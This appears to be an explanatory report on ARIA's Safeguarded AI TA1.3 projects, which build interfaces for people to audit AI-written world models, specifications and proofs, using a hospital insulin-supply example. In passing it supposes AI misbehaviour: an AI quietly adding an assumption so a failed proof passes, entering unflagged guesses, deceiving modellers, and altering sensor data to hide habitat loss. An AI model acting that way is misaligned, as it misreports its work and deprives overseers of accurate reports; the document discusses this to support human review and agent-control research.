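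Proof assistants already have some of the tools an auditor needs. *An Extensible User Interface for Lean 4* (Nawrocki, Ayers and Ebner, 2023) describes an interface, now part of the standard Lean software, that keeps the expressions on screen linked to the formal objects they stand for. Users can click on part of a formula to see what type of thing it is or jump to its definition. They can also add their own displays, such as diagrams, whose labels stay clickable. An auditor who clicked on "stock" could find out within seconds that the definition counts expired packs. But the auditor has to be suspicious enough to click and able to read the definition.

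*QED in Context* (Shi, Torczon and colleagues, 2025) studied how people use these tools. The researchers watched 30 users of Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, for about an hour each as they worked on their own projects and explained what they were doing. They then looked for common patterns in 43 hours of recordings.

Even these specialists, 18 of them PhD students, struggled with the details. Eighteen of the specialists had trouble getting a command to do what they wanted, and eleven complained about an error message. One had 44 lines of variables and assumptions on screen, only a few of them relevant. A supply-chain planner would presumably find such a screen useless, so an auditing tool needs to do far more than add clickable formulas.

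The most important finding for auditing is that 14 of the 30 users realised in the middle of a proof that they had to revise the statement they were proving. Two users found errors in their statements because the proof required them to show something plainly false. Another spent half an hour rewriting a statement and returning to the proof to test each version. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) cites an earlier, month-long study of Rocq users in which more than 75% of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications.

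People who write proofs therefore find mistakes in their statements as they work. If an AI writes the proof, the planner loses that opportunity. Worse, the AI may get past a failed proof by adding an assumption. It might fail to prove the statement for deliveries of up to eight days, then succeed by assuming they take at most three. The finished theorem would look the same as if the AI had assumed three days from the start. An auditing interface should therefore keep the failed attempts and list every change the AI made to the statement or the model, because a planner would learn far more from these than from the successful proof.

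### Explanations that people can check

An AI could also explain the model and the theorem in ordinary language, but a fluent explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's advice, and that explanations don't do this in many of the settings researchers have studied.

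For example, an AI might explain that the model uses a delivery time of three days because the supplier's contract promises it. That explanation sounds reasonable but leaves out customs. A list of the last 36 delivery times would be more useful because the planner can compare it with the hospital's own records. Better still, the AI could ask the planner whether anything has ever delayed a delivery by more than a day, since the planner may know things the AI doesn't.

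One Lean user told Shi and colleagues about certain powerful automated steps in a proof, "I'm just going to trust it." This is reasonable, since Lean has checked the step. It can be dangerous for a planner to trust an AI's model of customs in the same way, because there is no checker to verify it.

### Models too large or uncertain to audit

Dickson doubts that researchers can soon build world models good enough to support strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating entire human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body's starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

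Dickson's other example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, according to an analysis Dickson cites. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but also complains that many papers "substantially over-claim".

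Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can allow for everything that might happen, and more, which Ammann calls a "sound overapproximation". In the hospital's model, "three days" would become "anything from three to eight days". The proof for a policy of reordering at 80 packs then covers every delivery time in that range, so nobody has to predict which deliveries customs will hold.

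This answers Dickson's premise that a guarantee needs a precise model and complete starting data. But somebody still has to know that the model leaves out nothing important, and the new guarantee would not hold if a delivery took nine days.

Ammann's own treatment of viruses has this weakness. Ammann proposes checking whether any protein a virus produces could interact with proteins on the surface of human cells so as to let the virus in. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable for the sake of caution. But it covers only viral entry, so it misses another danger Dickson had pointed out, just as the hospital's model misses customs. DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

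The two agree more than their titles suggest. Dickson accepts that proofs may cover rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. Ammann thinks that even guarantees for short periods are useful, and accepts that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individual people do. Dalrymple's example specification allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, so Dickson's claim that advocates mostly expect failure rates of zero is wrong at least for Dalrymple.

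Dickson and Ammann disagree more about what AI can contribute. Dickson expected it to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would transform modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest changes to models and produce counterexamples, but doesn't want to automate modelling completely, because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could end up in the model. Keeping people involved makes the planner's knowledge of customs more important, but it's unclear how much of a large model a planner can review.

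Overapproximation can reduce the amount of reading. A single range of three to eight days could replace separate models of customs, breakdowns and bad weather, and a planner can judge from experience whether eight days is long enough. In return, the hospital must hold more stock, some of which may expire, and if the ranges become too wide, no affordable policy will pass. For drug deliveries this tradeoff is probably worthwhile, so Dickson's objection is much weaker there than for viruses.

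## The three TA1.3 projects

ARIA is paying three teams to build tools for this kind of review. HASH, the software company that coordinates TA1.3, runs a project called UHURA. Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, is building GAIOS. The University of Michigan's Future of Programming lab studies how people and AI agents can write programs together. Ink & Switch's September 2025 newsletter, *ARIA Safeguarded AI Programme, new faces*, names HASH, Michigan and the Topos Institute as partners in its "little sub-group".

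### The awards

ARIA's 2025 call offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams across TA1.3 and TA1.2, the area that builds the underlying database and proof-checking software. TA1.3 projects were to last 30 months. Teams must release their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, publish everything else under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, and promise not to use any patents aggressively. ARIA hoped the tools would eventually support a worldwide system in which many parties could verify statements about AI. Open code also makes the trust base easier to check, because outsiders can examine how an interface chooses what to show a planner.

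ARIA's spending records give amounts by company rather than by project. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists a £3,202,021 contract with Ink & Switch, dated 14 July 2025, and a £3,039,947 contract with HASH, dated 30 July. Neither entry mentions GAIOS or UHURA, but both come under Safeguarded AI and the dates fit. HASH's contract lasts 30 months. Ink & Switch's is listed as 42 months, which would run about a year past the programme's planned end. Ink & Switch describes 30 months of work, so the longer figure may be a mistake.

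### UHURA

HASH named UHURA after the translator in *Star Trek* and wants it to be a single interface to all the programme's tools. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published in June, Vilkinsons and HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, describe what they have learned so far.

Vilkinsons gives an illustrative example of a supply chain that may look like a ten-step process but really has 50 steps, 20 branches and several policies for escalating problems. If each branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, a delivery could take more than a million different routes, too many for anyone to audit one by one. A ten-step summary is much easier to read, but it leaves out four-fifths of the steps, and the customs hold could easily be among them.

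According to Vilkinsons, most of the important facts are unstated, and company data often leaves out the decisions that shape how a system works. For example, a hospital's records might show that it received 60 packs instead of 100, but not that a planner had sent the other 40 to a hospital in greater need. An AI that had only the records might conclude that the supplier was unreliable. Vilkinsons and Morinan were speaking in a promotional interview, but they had plenty of relevant experience, including more than 80 interviews from HASH's separate supply-chain project.

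Morinan adds that people on the programme sometimes took a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". If specialists have this trouble, planners will too. HASH's SemType, a public registry of data types, could help. Vilkinsons describes it as a shared vocabulary for people and AI agents. "Usable stock" and "total stock" could be separate entries, though somebody would still have to realise that the hospital needs both.

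HASH's main tool for world models is Petrinaut, a free editor for Petri nets that runs in a browser. HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) explains how someone with no formal training can use it:

1. The planner describes the process in ordinary language.
2. An AI assistant asks a few questions about the main states, the events that connect them, what to measure and which what-if scenarios to explore. If the planner is unsure of something, the assistant can make a guess.
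3. The assistant draws the net and adds details such as delays, probabilities and tokens with their own properties. A token for a shipment might carry a weight and a destination.
4. It reads the editor's error messages and corrects any code that doesn't compile.
5. The planner runs the model, changes the settings and runs it again, then edits the diagram or passes it to someone else to approve.

HASH says that this takes minutes rather than days. The automatic corrections make the assistant more reliable at writing code, but they don't catch unrealistic assumptions, since a net in which every delivery takes three days still compiles. The assistant's guesses are a bigger problem. If the planner doesn't know how long customs can hold a delivery and the assistant enters one day, an auditor needs to see that nobody supplied that number, or it will look as trustworthy as the rest.

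HASH also says that users can run many simulations at once to see the best case, the worst case and everything in between. What they see is the worst case among the runs they happened to do. Suppose a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a shortage in any month, ten times the limit in Dalrymple's example. The chance that 1,000 simulated months contain no shortage at all is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

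To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a shortage. A computer can easily do this if the model is small, but a planner who watches 50 successful runs learns very little about rare disasters.

Formal proof could do better, and HASH chose Petri nets partly because people can verify them before running anything. This works best for basic nets, where an algorithm can always determine whether the net can reach a given bad state, although it may take impractically long. Petrinaut's extra features make the nets more realistic but harder to verify. Once modellers can attach arbitrary conditions to transitions, no algorithm can determine this for every net. Some of these nets will still have proofs, but a planner can't assume that a model is provable just because it is a Petri net.

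Brunch, HASH's other main tool for TA1.3, helps people write specifications. Its documentation, *Brunch*, describes an AI-led interview that turns a rough idea into a structured specification in four phases: grounding, design, requirements and acceptance criteria. The user works through the phases in a browser, and Brunch saves its records in a database on the user's computer.

In the insulin case, grounding might establish which depots and hospitals are involved, and design might settle who can override the controller. A requirement might be that no hospital runs out of usable insulin. The acceptance criteria could then include a concrete case, such as a hospital with only eight expired vials, which should count as having run out. Cases like this are probably the most useful part for an auditor, given how much TiCoder's users improved when they judged examples. But someone still has to translate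 the structured specification into a logical formula, and they can put "for every patient" in the wrong place.

HASH created Brunch's public code repository on 16 March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Brunch* (2026), an entry in a directory of open-source software. Anyone can install Brunch, but HASH calls it "immature" and does not yet recommend using it. Petrinaut is further along and has a free public demo.

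In its descriptions of the two tools, HASH reports no experiment on whether they help users catch more errors. A useful experiment would be fairly easy to run, since HASH already knows more than 80 people it could invite. It could remove the customs step from one model, change a probability in another, and test whether planners who review the models in Petrinaut catch more of these errors than planners who review written descriptions.

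### GAIOS

In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, Ink & Switch explains that it joined the programme because Dalrymple recognised that people who work with untrusted collaborators need version control and a way to review the history. An AI that edits a safety model is one such collaborator.

Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* presents GAIOS as a shared platform on which the programme's teams can combine their modelling and simulation tools. Longterm Wiki, an online directory, lists Peter van Hardenberg, who directs Ink & Switch, and Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge University as the project's leaders. The directory dates the award to January 2024, but that can't be right, because ARIA didn't open the call until February 2025.

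The lab is building GAIOS from Patchwork, its earlier collaborative editor, in which it had already tried out a way to review AI edits. Ink & Switch's *AI bots in version control* describes a demonstration in which a bot corrected prose to match a style guide. With the drug model from the previous section, the same process would go like this:

1. The AI opens a branch, a separate version that it can change without affecting the main one.
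2. On the branch, it widens the delivery time from three days to anything from three to eight, and raises the reorder level from 40 packs to 80.
3. The software highlights both differences for the planner. The AI can also attach a comment explaining each change.
4. The planner accepts both changes, one of them or neither.
5. The history shows which of the accepted edits came from the AI.

Ink & Switch found the comments helpful in deciding whether to accept an edit. The bots were useful for applying a style guide and cleaning up voice transcripts, where most sentences can be corrected one at a time, but the parts of a safety model depend on each other. Suppose the planner accepts the longer delivery times, because customs delays are real, but rejects the higher reorder level, because the extra stock costs too much. The AI's proof that the hospital never runs out relied on both changes. With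 only the longer delivery times, an eight-day delivery leaves the hospital without stock for four days. The software should withdraw the certificate and look for a new one whenever someone accepts only part of a branch.

Automerge, the lab's open-source library, provides the version history. People and agents each edit their own copy, and Automerge combines the changes so that everyone ends up with the same document. It can't ensure that the combined document is safe. For example, suppose the hospital reorders at 80 packs and also has an emergency supplier. One agent lowers the reorder level to 50 because the emergency supplier can cover a long delay. Meanwhile, another agent removes the emergency supplier because 80 packs are enough to wait out a customs hold. Each change is safe by itself, and Automerge could combine them without a conflict because they affect different parts of the model.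 The next five-day hold would then leave the hospital without stock for three days.

The programme's database work may help here. Ammann wants the database to flag any constraint that a merge violates, and to be able to require a proof before it accepts a change. The agents' edits would then fail when merged, provided somebody had entered "the hospital never runs out" as a constraint.

Keyhive controls who has access to each document. A hospital could use it to share the customs part of a model with a broker while keeping patient records private. Ink & Switch has prototyped a sharing menu that works much like the one in Google Docs. Because people can edit offline, someone who has lost access could later submit a backdated change, which matters for audits. The lab was still working on blocking such changes when it described Keyhive's integration into GAIOS.

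The lab had also found that its servers sometimes timed out when documents were very active or versions differed greatly. Several hundred AI agents working overnight would produce these conditions. Ink & Switch is developing a new synchronisation method, Subduction, which splits documents into chunks and sends each copy only what it is missing.

Geolog, a more ambitious part of the work, draws on Automerge and the programme's mathematical research to create what the lab calls "collaborative auditable data structures", with encryption and access rights. If it works, a planner should be able to trace any suspicious change to the agent that made it, but would also need the agent's evidence to judge the change.

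GAIOS is most useful for auditing changes to world models, though the same approach could work for specifications. Much of its foundation is already public. Keyhive was released as open source in March 2025 and Automerge 3 launched in July 2025, according to *Dispatch*, Ink & Switch's newsletter archive, so both came out before or around the time ARIA signed the contract. In its first public update on GAIOS, the lab promised to share the source code over the following year. On Manifund, it calls failure to meet all of the programme's goals "the likely outcome", though it expects to produce useful open-source components either way.

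The lab's evidence about reviewing AI edits comes from its own use of the tools, not from a controlled test of how many errors people catch. Highlighting should help people notice bad changes, but it could also distract them from omissions. For example, a planner who concentrates on two highlighted edits may not notice that the model has no customs step.

### Hazel and the Michigan project

Cyrus Omar's team at Michigan, which includes Andrew Blinn and Thomas Porter, works on collaboration with AI agents in a "type-theoretic" environment. There, every part of a program has a type, meaning the kind of thing it is, such as a number or a list of deliveries. Software can then check that the parts fit together. Few details of the funded project are public, so the best guide to the team's approach is Hazel, an editor the team was already developing before the programme.

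Most programming tools refuse to run an unfinished program. Hazel puts a "typed hole" wherever something is missing and runs the rest. Suppose a planner wants to calculate how much stock is left when a delayed delivery arrives, but nobody knows how long customs might hold it. The program would contain

$$40-10\times(3+\square),$$

where the box is a hole that needs a number. Hazel can calculate everything that doesn't depend on the hole and leave this result visibly unfinished. An AI agent that tries to fill the hole can find out that it needs a number and which other parts of the program it may use. If it puts in a hospital's name instead, the editor marks the error.

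Holes are better than guesses for auditing because they show the planner that a fact is missing and which results depend on it. If an AI instead fills in "one day" for the customs hold, the program produces an answer and the planner may never question the number. But holes only help if the AI leaves them where it lacks a fact. Type checking in Hazel also doesn't distinguish a right number from a wrong one, so it would accept zero as readily as five. More expressive types can rule out more mistakes. In Lean, a type can state an entire theorem, and a hole can stand for a missing proof.

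Before ARIA's call, Omar had also worked on limiting what AI agents can do. In 2024, he, Ferris and Madhavapeddy proposed a system called Bastion in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*. They worried, for instance, that an agent working on conservation projects might alter sensor data to hide habitat loss. In Bastion, people would write safety policies together in a kind of wiki that mixes code, prose and diagrams. A verified checker would then let an agent use only the commands that the policy permits.

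One part of the design greatly reduces what people have to check. Suppose the policy gives an agent a basic list of folders, $B$, that it may change. A second AI looks at the agent's task and produces a list, $R$, of folders that the task doesn't require. The agent may change only

$$B\setminus R,$$

meaning everything in $B$ that is not in $R$. Whatever the second AI puts in $R$, the result can never include a folder outside $B$. If it makes a mistake, the agent may lack a folder it needs or keep one it doesn't need, but it can't gain access that people never approved. They can therefore check $B$ once and don't have to review the second AI's decision for every task.

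This works well for access to files, where the computer controls what happens. Omar and colleagues also wanted agents to prove that their actions would probably have the intended effects in the real world. Such a proof needs an accurate world model, so people would again have to check the model for things like customs holds.

Hazel could help people inspect a world model or specification written as a program, and Bastion would help them approve rules for an agent. Both began before the TA1.3 work, and neither is evidence that the funded project helps people find errors. No published trial appears to have tested this for any of the three projects.

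### The 12-month decision

ARIA was due to decide after 12 months whether each project should continue, which for HASH and Ink & Switch meant July 2026. ARIA does not appear to have announced the results, but its spending suggests that the work is going ahead. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) shows that on 21 April it expanded the scope of Ink & Switch's contract and added £1,713,263, bringing the total to £4,915,284. ARIA is unlikely to have increased the contract by more than half if it expected to close the project three months later.

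In June it also added £301,087 to a University of Michigan grant, bringing the total to £848,977. The record doesn't list the grant's programme, but the grant is probably for Omar's project.

HASH received a much larger increase of £5,690,528, but on a different contract, originally worth about £818,000 and presumably for its supply-chain work. ARIA lists only increases of more than half a contract's original value, so a smaller addition to the interface contract would not appear. The June interview presents UHURA as a continuing project. When asked what progress would look like over the next year, Vilkinsons included helping people "use AI with greater confidence". That is a risky goal without a measure of accuracy, since the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment who knew formal methods were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.
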